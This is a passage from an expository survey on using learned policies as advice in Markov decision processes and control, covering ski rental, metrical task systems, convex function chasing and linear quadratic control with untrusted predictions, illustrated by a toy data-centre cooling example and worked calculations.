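# Learned policies as advice in Markov decision processes: guarantees on performance and safety

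## Markov decision processes, learned policies and the two guarantees

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. At each step, an agent sees a state, picks an action, incurs a cost or earns a reward, and moves to a random next state that depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Machine learning produces policies that do well on average in many such problems, but usually nobody can prove a limit on how badly they might do. Some older and simpler policies do worse under typical conditions but have a proven limit. Learning-augmented algorithms treat the learned policy as advice and try to keep most of its advantage while staying close to the older policy's limit.

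Computer scientists first developed this idea for online algorithms, which must act before the rest of their input arrives. The definitions there are exact and the examples are small. Extending the idea to MDPs is harder, mainly because each action affects which states come up later.

### A cooling plant as an MDP

Data centre cooling is a convenient example. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) puts cooling at 35% of a data centre's electricity use and notes that existing controllers often hold a temperature target regardless of the energy bill. Such a controller can consist of a few rules. The one in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for a building with a target of 22°C, raises its setting by half a degree when the sensor reads 21.2°C or less, lowers it by half a degree at 22.8°C or more, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

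A controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error to reduce a measured penalty) can respond to much more than a rule-based one. In *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, the learned policy kept server temperatures in the ideal range even on installations larger than any it was trained on. The rule-based controller, following the industry standard ASHRAE Guideline 36, cooled idle servers and let temperatures drift out of that range.

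Some engineers have run learned and rule-based controllers together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments by Luo and colleagues on two commercial buildings, in which a learned agent recommends settings and hands control back to the plant's existing rules whenever it finds no safe action. (The survey does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source.) Handing control back is a sensible safeguard, but it does not by itself quantify the worst case, which requires a Markov decision process model.

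A toy example with invented numbers is a server hall whose state each hour is normal or hot. The action is either reduced cooling, which costs 1, or full cooling, which costs 3, and every hour that begins hot adds a penalty of 10. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. Under full cooling, the hall is always normal an hour later. Under reduced cooling, a normal hall becomes hot with probability 0.1 and a hot hall stays hot. The hall starts normal, and the horizon T, the number of steps, is 3.

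Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, use a more general version, in which states and actions can be continuous and both costs and transition probabilities can change from step to step. With xₜ for the state at step t and cₜ for the cost, the expected total cost of a policy π is

J(π) = E[ the sum of cₜ(xₜ, πₜ(xₜ)) over t = 0, 1, …, T−1 ],

and J* is the lowest value that any policy can reach. The Q-function, Qₜ(x, u), is the expected total cost from step t onwards of taking action u in state x and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

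Qₜ(x, u) = cₜ(x, u) + E[Vₜ₊₁(next state)], where Vₜ(x) is the smallest Qₜ(x, u) over all actions u,

and V is zero once the horizon has passed. One solves it backwards. In the last hour reduced cooling is best in either state, at a cost of 1 in a normal hall and 11 in a hot one. In the middle hour of a normal hall, reduced cooling has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 3 and full cooling one of 3 + 1 = 4. In a hot hall the values are 22 and 14, so full cooling wins. In the first hour reduced cooling comes to 1 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 14 = 5.1, against 6 for full cooling. So J* is 5.1, and the best policy reduces cooling in a normal hall and turns it up in a hot one, except in the last hour, when there is no future left to protect. Full cooling in every hour costs 9.

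### Where guarantees come from, and why learned policies lack them

Suppose training has found exactly this best policy, and the operator then adds servers. In a realistic case from *DCoPilot* (2026), going from 10 to 15 servers per rack raises the heat load from 700 to 900 kW and requires a new control policy, although the states and actions keep the same form. The learned policy's inputs may not show that it is out of date. In the toy hall, suppose the extra heat raises the chance of overheating under reduced cooling from 0.1 to 0.5. In a second variant, the heat penalty also rises to 100.

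| Environment | Best possible cost | Learned policy | Full cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5.1 | 5.1 | 9 |
| More servers | 7 | 11.5 | 9 |
| More servers, heat penalty 100 | 7 | 79 | 9 |

The learned policy's cost has no ceiling, since a larger penalty always makes it worse.

A shift in the environment is only one cause of this. Li and colleagues also list biased training data, sample inefficiency and policy collapse, in which performance breaks down during training. For example, logs from years of full cooling are biased because they contain no hot hours, and so no information about how to get out of one. Too little data can also hide a risk. The chance of seeing no overheating in twenty hours of reduced cooling is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and a policy fitted to such a record would treat reduced cooling as free of risk. *Learning-augmented Online Algorithm for Two-level Ski-rental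 Problem* (2024) adds outliers and deliberate adversaries to these causes.

Full cooling, by contrast, is guaranteed to cost at most 3 times as much as the best possible policy, whatever the chance of overheating and whatever the penalty. This is because it costs 3 an hour and keeps the hall normal, and no policy costs less than 1 an hour. A policy with a proven bound like this can serve as the baseline policy. The proof assumes that full cooling keeps a normal hall normal, so it fails if the new servers produce more heat than the chillers can remove.

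A controller does not have a worst-case ratio merely because it is long established and trusted. The Guideline 36 controller in *LC-Opt* is standard practice, yet it let temperatures drift. As suitable baselines, Li and colleagues suggest competitive control, which designs controllers with proven performance even under adversarial disturbances, and model predictive control, which plans over a forecast of the coming steps and replans as it goes. For one class of linear systems, they report a bound that does not grow with the horizon. For MDPs with finitely many states and actions, they describe which baselines qualify but give no numerical bound, so a user would have to supply one.

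### Consistency and robustness in ski rental

The exact definitions come from online algorithms, where ski rental is the usual first example. A skier can rent for 1 a day or buy for 10, without knowing how long the season will last. With hindsight, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of 10 and the number of days. The competitive ratio of a rule is the largest possible ratio of its cost to that hindsight cost. Without a forecast, the best deterministic rule is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. This costs at most 19 when the hindsight cost is 10, so the competitive ratio is 1.9. As the purchase price rises, this ratio approaches 2.

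The skier may also have a forecast of the season's length, from a model of unknown quality. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a revision of their 2018 paper, judge an algorithm that uses such a forecast by two numbers. Consistency is its competitive ratio when the forecast is correct. Robustness is a bound on the ratio that holds however wrong the forecast is. A skier who always follows the forecast, buying on day 1 if it predicts ten days or more and renting throughout otherwise, has perfect consistency but no robustness. If the forecast is for a short season and the snow lasts 200 days, the skier pays 200 in rent, when buying on day 1 would have cost 10.

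Their fix is to wait before buying, even when the forecast is for a long season. It uses a parameter θ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is for at least b days, where b is the purchase price and rent is 1 a day, the skier buys at the start of day θb. Otherwise the skier buys at the start of day b/θ. Both days are rounded up. This rule is (1 + θ)-consistent and (1 + 1/θ)-robust. For example, with b = 10, θ = 0.5 and a forecast of a long season, the skier rents for four days and buys on day 5, spending 14 in total. If the season lasts 20 days, the forecast was right and the best choice was to buy on day 1 for 10, so the ratio is 1.4, under the consistency bound of 1.5. If the season ends after 5 days, renting throughout would have cost 5, so the ratio is 2.8, under the robustness bound of 3.

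After a correct long forecast, the skier pays b plus at most θb in rent, while the optimal cost is b. A wrong long forecast is worst when the season ends on the day of purchase, because the skier still pays (1 + θ)b but the optimal cost is only θb. A wrong short forecast can be slightly worse. For example, with b = 10 and θ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 20 and pays 29, while the optimal cost is 10.

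| θ | Day of purchase (long / short forecast) | Worst ratio, forecast right | Worst ratio, forecast wrong | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 / 50 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 1.2 and 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 / 20 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 and 3 |
| 1 | 10 / 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 and 2 |

When the forecast is somewhat wrong, an intermediate bound applies, 1 + θ + η/((1 − θ) × hindsight cost), where η is the error in days. A forecast of 12 days for a season of 9 gives a bound of about 2.17, while the true ratio is 14/9, or 1.56. According to the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), no deterministic rule improves on both of the main bounds at once when b is large. Randomising the day of purchase, however, lowers the consistency bound of Kumar and colleagues from 1.5 to about 1.27 at θ = 0.5.

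The parameter θ is used only in this example. Kumar and colleagues call it λ, and it falls as trust in the forecast rises. Li and colleagues use a λ that increases with trust, from 0 for following the baseline to 1 for following the learned policy, and the MDP results below use their convention. The literature is inconsistent on this point, and *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) includes a footnote translating one convention into another.

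The word "consistency" can also mislead, because papers define it differently. *Online Line Aggregation with Deadlines* (2026) compares the algorithm's cost with the cost of following the advice, whereas Kumar and colleagues compare it with the hindsight optimum. The two definitions agree when the advice is optimal. If the advice costs 20% more than the optimum, an algorithm that is 1.5-consistent by the first definition may cost up to 1.8 times the optimum.

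### Ratio of expectations and regret

In an MDP, the cost of an action depends partly on chance, so Li and colleagues replace the competitive ratio with the ratio of expectations, J(π)/J*. They call an algorithm k-consistent if this ratio is at most k for every MDP in their class when the advice has no error, and l-robust if it is at most l however large the error. ROB is the proven upper bound on the baseline policy's ratio. In the toy hall, ROB is 3, but the actual ratio of full cooling is 9/5.1, or 1.76, in the training environment and 9/7, or 1.29, after the change.

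The comparison is less demanding than the one in ski rental, because the policy behind J* knows the transition probabilities but not the outcomes. An operator who knew in advance in which hours reduced cooling would go wrong could average 3.4 in the training environment, against a J* of 5.1. The ratio also averages over random outcomes. Kim and Fan (2026) illustrate the effect in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* with an example in which skis cost 3 to buy, and the season lasts one day with probability 0.8 and five days with probability 0.2. Buying on day 2 costs 1.6 on average, against an average hindsight cost of 1.4, so the ratio of expectations is 1.14. But if the season lasts two days, which has zero probability under this distribution, the skier pays 4 against 2. This matters for safety because a bound on the ratio of expectations does not limit the cost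 of any single run. Even the optimal policy in the toy hall has a 10% chance of overheating in the first hour, and such a run costs 15.

Regret measures the same gap as a difference. Against the optimal policy it is J(π) − J*, which Li and colleagues call dynamic regret; other authors compare with a different policy, so the comparison has to be stated each time. The two measures are linked by an identity,

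regret = (ratio of expectations − 1) × J*,

but a bound on one gives a useful bound on the other only when something is known about J*. From ratio to regret, one needs a ceiling. If no step costs more than C, then J* is at most CT, and a ratio of at most k means a regret of at most (k − 1)CT. That bound grows in proportion to the horizon: a ratio of 1.2 permits a regret of 2,000 when J* is 10,000.

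A vanishing regret per step guarantees a ratio close to 1 over long horizons if every step costs at least some fixed m > 0. J* is then at least mT, so a regret of at most R gives a ratio of at most 1 + R/(mT). With m = 1 and a regret of 2√T, the ratio is at most 1.2 after 100 steps and 1.02 after 10,000. Li and colleagues assume only that costs are positive at every step, which is a weaker condition and does not give this guarantee. If the best policy's costs run 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, J* stays below 2, and a constant regret of 1 keeps the ratio above 1.5 however long the horizon.

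### Two kinds of advice

Black-box advice from a learned policy is only a suggested action, such as "reduced cooling". Value advice, which Li and colleagues call grey-box advice, also includes the policy's estimate of the Q-function. In the toy hall, the estimates for the first hour would be 5.1 for reduced cooling and 6 for full cooling, so the user learns that ignoring the suggestion once would raise the estimated cost by only 0.9.

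These estimates may be wrong. After the operator adds servers, the true Q-values in the first hour are 10 for reduced cooling and 7 for full cooling, but an outdated policy would still give 5.1 and 6. Even so, estimates can be compared with the costs that follow, while a suggested action alone gives much less to check. Value advice requires a policy that estimates Q-values and chooses the action with the smallest one. Other learned policies, and any that a supplier keeps closed, can provide only the action.

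### What changes when actions have consequences

In ski rental, once we know the length of the season, we can calculate what every rule would have cost. Something similar is true of many online problems with more complex decisions. For example, the algorithm in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) simulates both the robust rule and the advice at every step, then takes the most robust action that keeps it close enough to the advice.

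In an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, the agent cannot calculate what another policy would have cost. In the setting of Li and colleagues, it observes only the cost it has just incurred and the state that follows. Suppose the operator follows advice to reduce cooling and the hall turns hot. The operator cannot observe what the next two hours would have cost under full cooling from the start, and so may never learn whether the advice was bad or just unlucky.

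Tossing a coin at the start and running one of the two policies throughout does not solve the problem either. In the worst environment of the toy hall, the average cost is (79 + 9)/2 = 44, compared with a best possible cost of 7, and this average rises with the heat penalty. Zhao and colleagues show more generally that a mixture has unbounded cost if it gives any weight to an algorithm with unbounded cost.

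Their survey, with literature searches up to September 2026, shows how uneven the field still is. It groups the theory into online optimisation, caching, learned data structures, graph problems and mechanism design, with no category for MDPs, although the search was not exhaustive and results for MDPs do exist. The closest problems it covers are those with movement costs, where an algorithm that can consult only one predictor per round likewise never observes the others' costs. They list decisions that change later observations among the open problems, and find that existing tools for such feedback do not by themselves give consistency and robustness. They also warn that the trust parameter is normally fixed before the error is known, so adjusting trust along the way needs both an observable signal and a new proof.

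Deviating from the baseline policy can also raise the baseline's own later cost. The operator who tries reduced cooling for an hour and then returns to full cooling may be doing so in a hot hall. The remaining two hours then cost 16 instead of 6, so the old total of 9 no longer applies. In the toy hall, the extra cost stops at 10 because an hour of full cooling restores the normal state. If the heat had damaged the chillers, the extra cost could have continued to the end of the horizon. Proofs for MDPs therefore add a recovery condition, which requires the effect of one deviation to fade once the baseline policy resumes.

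## From online optimisation to systems that carry state

Some problems fall between ski rental and MDPs because a decision affects later costs, but only in ways that the decision-maker understands. In the simplest, the only link between steps is a cost for changing position. In others, a known equation determines how the state changes. Many of the techniques for combining advice with a baseline come from these problems.

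### Decisions with a cost of moving

*Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues, 2020) studies metrical task systems. A player occupies one of a set of states, with a known distance between any two. At each step, the player learns the current cost of every state, then stays or moves. The total cost of the step is the distance moved plus the cost of the chosen state. An operator who decides every hour how many servers to keep running faces such a problem, because the running cost depends on demand and starting a server costs extra.

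At each step, the advice is a state pₜ. Its error η is the total distance between the advised states and those of a good solution found in hindsight, whose cost is OFF. Even when η is small, the advised states may have high costs, since a state with a very high cost can lie right next to a good one. The algorithm therefore moves to the state x that minimises the sum of its current cost and 2 × dist(x, pₜ). Its total cost is at most OFF + 4η. By the triangle inequality, this total is at most the length of the advised path plus the minimised sums. The advised path is at most 2η longer than the hindsight path, and the minimised sums add up to at most the hindsight solution's state costs plus 2η, because the algorithm could have chosen the hindsight states.

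With bad advice that cost has no useful limit, so Antoniadis and colleagues combine the rule with a baseline of competitive ratio C. The combination has a ratio of at most

9 × min{C, 1 + 4η/OFF}.

With OFF = 100 and η = 10, the second term gives 12.6. Because of the factor 9, this guarantee can improve on the baseline's guarantee only when C is above 9. This can happen in caching, where a computer must choose which pages to keep in a small fast memory. The standard rule, which evicts the least recently used page, has a ratio that grows in proportion to k, the number of pages that fit. A randomised combination replaces the 9 with 1 + ε, for any ε up to 1/4, but adds a term of order D/ε, where D is the largest distance between two states. On a short problem, that term can exceed the rest of the bound.

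For caching, Antoniadis and colleagues designed an algorithm that adjusts how much it relies on the advice as it runs. Its competitive ratio grows with the logarithm of η/OFF and is at most O(log k). In one experiment, with the least-recently-used rule as the advice, the algorithm performed about as well as that rule, and its worst-case guarantee is far better.

They also show that some perfectly accurate predictions are of little use. In weighted caching, where some pages cost more to fetch than others, an algorithm given the exact time of each page's next request still cannot get below the order of log k, which algorithms without predictions already achieve. What to predict is still an open question. *Compressing Value Predictions for Learning-Augmented Metrical Task Systems* (2026) studies value predictions, with tests on synthetic instances and public records from the Citi Bike hire scheme.

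### The limit on switching

The 9 comes from a way of hedging between two solutions. The solutions are like two walks that leave the same point in opposite directions along a line, where the length of each walk is its cost. The player follows the first until its cost reaches 1, goes back and follows the second until its cost reaches 2, returns to the first until 4, and so on. In the worst case, the cheaper solution costs slightly more than 2ᵏ, and the player turns back from it at 2ᵏ. By the time the player returns to that point, the excursions of length 1, 2, …, 2ᵏ⁺¹ have each cost double their length, and the last stretch adds 2ᵏ. The total is just under 9 × 2ᵏ.

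A player who has some faith in the advice can make its excursions along the advice longer than those along the baseline. Suppose the player follows the advice until its cost is a, crosses to the point where the baseline's cost is r, and then crosses back. Each crossing costs a + r, so the total is a + (a + r) + (r + a) = 3a + 2r. If the advice was right all along, following it throughout would have cost only a. The ratio gets close to 3 when r is small, but no lower. The player needs both crossings, because never leaving the advice would give up robustness and never returning to it would give up consistency.

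In *Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with Black-Box Advice*, Christianson, Handina and Wierman (2022) formalise this picture for convex function chasing. The states are points in a space of any dimension, and each step's cost function is convex, so its value between two points never exceeds the weighted average of its values at those points. Consistency now compares the algorithm with the advice instead of the hindsight optimum. They prove that an algorithm which always plays either the advice's decision or the baseline's cannot have both consistency below 3 and finite robustness. The proof assumes a deterministic baseline that ignores the advice, and Euclidean distance, though they note that it extends to some other distances. Their switching algorithm gets arbitrarily close to this limit, with consistency 3 + O(ε) and robustness C · (5 + O(1/ε²)).

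The limit does not apply in some special cases. Suppose each step confines the player to a convex region inside the previous one, and the first region fits in a ball of radius r in d dimensions. A known baseline then has a total cost of at most r(d + 2). The player can follow the advice until ε times the advice's cost reaches that amount, then switch permanently to the baseline. Switching adds at most ε times the cost the advice had already incurred. This works only because the player can calculate an upper bound on the baseline's whole future cost beforehand.

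### Why interpolation does better

In general, the way to improve on 3 is to choose a point between the two decisions. Suppose the player always stays at the same fraction ν of the way from the baseline's point to the advice's point. By convexity, the cost of that position is at most ν times the advice's plus (1 − ν) times the baseline's. The triangle inequality gives the same bound for movement. The player's total cost is therefore at most the weighted average of the two totals, and the player can change ν gradually instead of incurring the cost of the whole move at once.

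If the costs are not convex, the halfway point may be the worst choice. For example, a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but averaging the two paths could steer it into the obstacle. For one family of non-convex costs, Christianson and colleagues cite a proof by Rutten and colleagues that robustness has to grow exponentially as the consistency target approaches 1. The toy server hall has no halfway point because it has only two levels of cooling.

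At each step, their algorithm for bounded problems, BDINTERP, compares the total costs of the baseline and the advice so far. If the baseline's total is at least δ times the advice's, the player adopts the advice's decision. Otherwise, the player takes the same relative position between the two new decisions as it held between the previous two, then moves towards the baseline by at most γ times the advice's cost in that step. The parameters satisfy 2γ + 2δ = ε.

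The more general algorithm, INTERP, does not require a bound on the distance between the two decisions, but its consistency guarantee is weaker. Its constant √2 applies in Euclidean space and in other spaces with a notion of right angles. In the table, C is again the baseline's competitive ratio, and the numerical examples use γ = δ.

| Algorithm | Consistency | Robustness, as a multiple of C | Example with ε = 0.5 |
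|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 3 + O(ε) | 5 + O(1/ε²) | – |
| INTERP | √2 + ε | O(1/ε²) | 1.91 and about 96 |
| BDINTERP, decisions at most D apart | 1 + ε | O(D/ε) | 1.5 and 21, if D = 1 |

BDINTERP's guarantee also requires the baseline's total cost to be at least 1, which fixes the unit in which D is measured. The constants are large enough that, with a 10-competitive baseline, the bound in the INTERP example is about 960 times the optimal cost. Typical behaviour may be far better than these upper bounds, but they give an operator a usable worst-case figure only if D is small. The 2026 battery algorithm described earlier works on a similar principle.

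### Trusting a forecast of disturbances

In all these problems the player chooses the next state outright. A physical system also moves by itself. Linear quadratic control describes such a system by

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

where x is the state, u is the action, w is a disturbance such as wind or unexpected demand, and A and B are known matrices. The cost of each step is quadratic, xᵀQx + uᵀRu, with Q and R also known. Without any forecast, the usual controller is the linear quadratic regulator, u = −Kx. One computes K from A, B, Q and R by way of a matrix P that measures the future cost of starting in each state. Under this controller the state evolves by the closed-loop matrix F = A − BK, whose powers shrink towards zero.

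*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (2021) adds a forecast ŵ of the coming disturbances and a trust parameter λ:

uₜ = −Kxₜ − λ(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹Bᵀ(Pŵₜ + FᵀPŵₜ₊₁ + (Fᵀ)²Pŵₜ₊₂ + …).

With λ = 0 this is the regulator, and with λ = 1 it is the best possible controller for a correct forecast. For example, if A, B, Q and R are all 1, then P is 1.618, K is 0.618 and F is 0.382, and the controller becomes

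uₜ = −0.618xₜ − 0.618λ(ŵₜ + 0.382ŵₜ₊₁ + 0.146ŵₜ₊₂ + …).

Suppose the true disturbance is 1 at every step. The best response is to cancel it with u = −1, at a cost of 1 per step. The λ-controller then has the following long-run cost.

| λ | Forecast right (ŵ = 1) | Forecast reversed (ŵ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 6.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 11.47 |

The general bound follows from an exact formula for the excess cost. For a sequence of disturbances v, let ψₜ(v) stand for the weighted sum Pvₜ + FᵀPvₜ₊₁ + …, and let H = B(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹Bᵀ. The controller's cost exceeds the hindsight optimum OPT by the sum over t of ψₜ(w − λŵ)ᵀHψₜ(w − λŵ). One then splits w − λŵ into λ(w − ŵ) and (1 − λ)w. Let Err be the sum of the squared lengths of ψₜ(w − ŵ), which is the prediction error, and let W be the same sum for ŵ. The competitive ratio is at most

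1 + 2‖H‖ × min{ λ²Err/OPT + (1 − λ)²/g, 1/g + λ²W/OPT },

where g is a positive constant that depends only on A, B, Q and R. The first expression grows in proportion to the error, at a rate of λ². The second does not contain the error, so it provides the robustness.

However, it contains the ratio W/OPT, which can be large. If the forecast is 1 at every step but no disturbance occurs, the optimal cost is only what the initial state requires, while the controller with λ = 0.5 in the scalar example incurs a cost of 0.65 per step for as long as it runs. A fixed robustness constant therefore needs a further condition, such as a bound on the size of the forecasts by a fixed multiple of the optimal cost.

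### Tuning the trust parameter online

Nobody knows the best λ in advance, but this controller can estimate it. After each step it can calculate the disturbance that has just occurred, because wₜ = xₜ₊₁ − Axₜ − Buₜ and every term on the right is known. The self-tuning version in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* sets λ to the value that would have minimised the excess cost so far:

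λₜ = Σ ψₛ(w)ᵀHψₛ(ŵ) / Σ ψₛ(ŵ)ᵀHψₛ(ŵ),

with sums over the past steps s and with each ψ cut off at the last observed disturbance. This is a least-squares fit of the real disturbances to the forecast ones. A forecast that is always twice too large, for example, gets λ = 0.5, which corrects it exactly.

The resulting ratio is at most 1 + O(Err)/(Θ(1) + Θ(Err)) + O(μ), where μ measures how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over time. The fraction levels off as the error grows, whereas the fixed-λ bound can become arbitrarily large. If the disturbances keep changing, the O(μ) term dominates, because past errors are then of little use for predicting later ones.

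Two steps in the paper's analysis are incomplete. First, the paper assumes that λₜ lies between 0 and 1, but its formula does not enforce this. For example, a steady forecast of 1 and a steady disturbance of 3 give λ = 3. Second, the lemma that compares the tuned λₜ with the best fixed λ includes the squared differences between each λₜ and the final value but omits a cross term. In an example with A = 0 and B = Q = R = 1, the forecast is 1 at every step, the actual disturbances are 0, 1, 0, 1, and λ starts at 0. The tuned controller's cost then exceeds that of the best fixed λ by 0.347, while the lemma's bound is 0.264. This does not refute the theorem, because alternating disturbances also make μ large, but a complete proof must bound the cross term. In this scalar case, a standard argument for quadratic losses would do so, but it would add a term that grows with the logarithm of the horizon.

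A single λ also cannot set a separate level of trust for each source of disturbance. A drone may have an excellent forecast of the wind and a poor one of its shifting load. *Disentangling Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted ML Predictions* (Li, Liu and Yue, 2024) models the disturbance as a combination of latent components. Its controller, DISC, learns online how much to rely on the predictions. It is near-optimal when the predictions are precise and keeps a worst-case competitive ratio when they are badly wrong.

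Lin, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing the Value of Predictions in Control*, point out that guarantees based on prediction error ignore how predictions and disturbances depend on each other. They instead measure how much the best use of the predictions lowers the cost, and derive a formula for this in linear quadratic control. Suppose that in the system with A = 0 the disturbance is +1 or −1 at random. A forecast that always has the wrong sign is off by 2 every time, yet a controller that reverses it halves its cost per step from 1 to 0.5. A forecast of zero is off by only 1 but doesn't lower the cost at all. A controller whose trust parameter must lie between 0 and 1 can't reverse the wrong-sign forecast, so it does best to ignore it, even though that forecast determines the disturbance exactly.

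### Mixing two stable controllers can produce an unstable one

The λ-controller can safely mix its two policies because both contain the same term −Kx and differ only in what they add for the forecast. The state still evolves by F for any λ, so forecast errors disturb the system without changing its stability. Mixing in a black-box policy doesn't guarantee stability, because that policy may respond to the state completely differently.

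Averaging two controllers that each stabilise a linear system can produce one that does not. For example, one controller might give a two-dimensional system the closed-loop matrix [[0.5, 4], [0, 0.5]] and another might give it [[0.5, 0], [4, 0.5]]. A linear system returns to zero when the spectral radius of its matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Both matrices have spectral radius 0.5, so both controllers stabilise the system. If B is invertible, the average of the two controllers has the average matrix, [[0.5, 2], [2, 0.5]], whose eigenvalues are 2.5 and −1.5. From a starting state of (1, 1), the first controller brings the state down to about 0.08 after ten steps, while the average controller pushes both coordinates past 9,500.

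Under each controller alone, only one coordinate feeds the other, so a disturbance passes through and dies out. Mixing the controllers makes each coordinate feed the other, so a disturbance can grow. With weight λ on one controller and 1 − λ on the other, the largest eigenvalue is 0.5 + 4√(λ(1 − λ)), so every λ between about 0.016 and 0.984 destabilises the system. Alternating the controllers at every step also destabilises it, multiplying the state by about 16.5 every two steps, which is faster growth than under the equal-weight average. The switching bounds in the earlier problems don't have to account for this instability, because there the player could always reach its chosen point for a penalty equal to the distance.

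Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, prove that the danger is general. For any system of at least two dimensions with an invertible B, any fixed λ strictly between 0 and 1, and any linear controller K₁, there is a second controller that is stabilising by itself but whose mixture with K₁ is unstable. Their theorem excludes only the case A − BK₁ = 0, but it needs to exclude every multiple of the identity matrix, as a lemma in their proof does. If A − BK₁ is 0.5 times the identity, for example, each eigenvalue of the mixture is a weighted average of 0.5 and an eigenvalue of the second closed-loop matrix, so it stays below 1 in absolute value.

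### Lowering trust over time

Their answer is to let the mixture last only for a limited time. They consider systems with a known linear part and an unknown remainder,

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + fₜ(xₜ, uₜ).

The baseline is the linear quadratic regulator for the known part, and the learned policy is a black box that returns an action for each state. The algorithm starts with λ = 1. At each later step, it computes a suggested value from the observations so far, much as in the linear case, and sets λ to the lower of that value and its previous value minus a fixed amount. Once λ reaches zero, it stays there. If the fixed amount is 0.01, the regulator has sole control after at most 100 steps, unless the state has already reached exactly zero.

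The system is stable mainly because the learned policy eventually loses its influence. Let c and the decay rate κ < 1 be constants with ‖Fᵗ‖ ≤ cκᵗ, and let L limit how fast the remainder f can change. Under the regulator alone, the state shrinks by a factor κ′ = κ + cL(1 + ‖K‖) per step, up to a constant. While the learned policy still has influence, the state may instead grow by a factor μ′ per step, which increases with the policy's error. If the handover happens at step t₀, the size of the state at step t is at most of the order of (μ′/κ′)^t₀ × κ′ᵗ times its initial size. With κ′ = 0.8, μ′ = 1.6 and a handover at step 10, the state could reach about 110 times its initial size, and the bound falls below the initial size by step 32. "Stable" here means that the system eventually recovers, but it does not guarantee that the state stays within the range a particular machine can withstand.

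The main assumption is that κ′ is below 1, which requires L < (1 − κ)/(c(1 + ‖K‖)). The remainder must also vanish at the target state, f(0) = 0. These conditions can be strict even for a regulator that looks very stable. For the closed-loop matrix [[0.5, 4], [0, 0.5]], the best choice of c and κ limits L to about 0.035/(1 + ‖K‖), so the unmodelled part of the system can be at most a few per cent of the size of the state and action. The limit is this tight despite the spectral radius of 0.5 because it also depends on c, which measures how much the state can grow before it shrinks.

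Li, Yang and colleagues also bound the competitive ratio, but only for good advice. The learned action must differ from the optimal one by at most a small fraction of the size of the state, and the remainder must be smaller still. With bad advice the algorithm is stable but has no cost guarantee, so it is not robust in the sense defined for ski rental. The bound also contains a term (1 − λ) × (the regulator's own bound), where λ is the value on which the trust parameter settles. λ is above zero only if the state reaches exactly zero in finite time. If the state only approaches zero, λ = 0 and the bound no longer reflects any benefit from having trusted a good policy.

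Their experiments are more encouraging than these conditions. They trained a charging policy for electric vehicles on data from May to August 2019 and tested it on periods before, during and after the first COVID-19 restrictions, which changed when people arrived to charge.

| Period | Learned policy alone | Adaptive mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Before COVID-19 | 1,602 | 1,489 |
| During | 766 | 840 |
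| After | 1,540 | 1,951 |

The figures are average total rewards, so higher is better. The mixture's reward was 7% lower in the conditions for which the policy had trained and 27% higher after habits had shifted. The theorem does not cover this result, because cars arrive whether or not any are charging, so f(0) is not zero. In a second test, balancing a pole on a cart, the regulator used masses set at twice their true values. Two of the four learned policies lost control when the pole started at a large angle, but the mixture stabilised the pole. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Black-Box Policies With Stability for Nonlinear Control*, later presented the approach as a way to certify a black-box policy.

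### What an MDP agent has to do without

All these algorithms decide how far to trust the advice by calculating something that the agent in a general MDP cannot calculate.

| Setting | How the state moves | Costs | What can be worked out afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrical task systems, convex function chasing | The player chooses it | Whole cost function visible before each decision | What the advice and the baseline would each have cost so far |
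| Linear quadratic control | Known A and B, unknown disturbance | Known | Every past disturbance, hence any controller's past cost |
| Nonlinear control with a known linear part | Known A and B, small unknown remainder | Known | The remainder, but only for states and actions that occurred |
| MDP with unknown transitions and costs | Unknown | Only the cost just paid | The agent's own path |

An MDP agent that has followed neither the advice nor the baseline throughout therefore cannot carry out BDINTERP's first step, which is to compare their running totals. The least-squares rule for λ fails for a similar reason, as the agent has no equation from which to recover the disturbance. Even if the agent knew the costs, it could not tell which states either policy would have visited without also knowing the dynamics.

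In the linear model, an engineer can also compute the powers of F and read off c and κ to find out, before the system runs, how quickly the effect of a wrong action will fade under the regulator. An MDP with unknown transition probabilities has no such matrix to inspect, so proofs have to assume the recovery condition.

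## When the baseline policy can recover from a deviation

An agent in an MDP cannot trace the baseline policy's path, but it can look up the baseline's action for its current state and measure how far its own action departs from that. If the recovery condition holds, a bound on these departures implies a bound on cost.

### The condition for distributions

Since transitions are random, a deviation changes the probabilities of later states. Li and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions, using the Wasserstein distance. If we picture two distributions as piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. Suppose one server hall is at 22°C for certain, while another is at 22°C with probability 0.9 and at 32°C with probability 0.1. A tenth of the sand has to move 10 degrees, so the distance is 1. For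 order p, we raise each distance to the power p before averaging and then take the pth root, which gives 3.16 here for p = 2.

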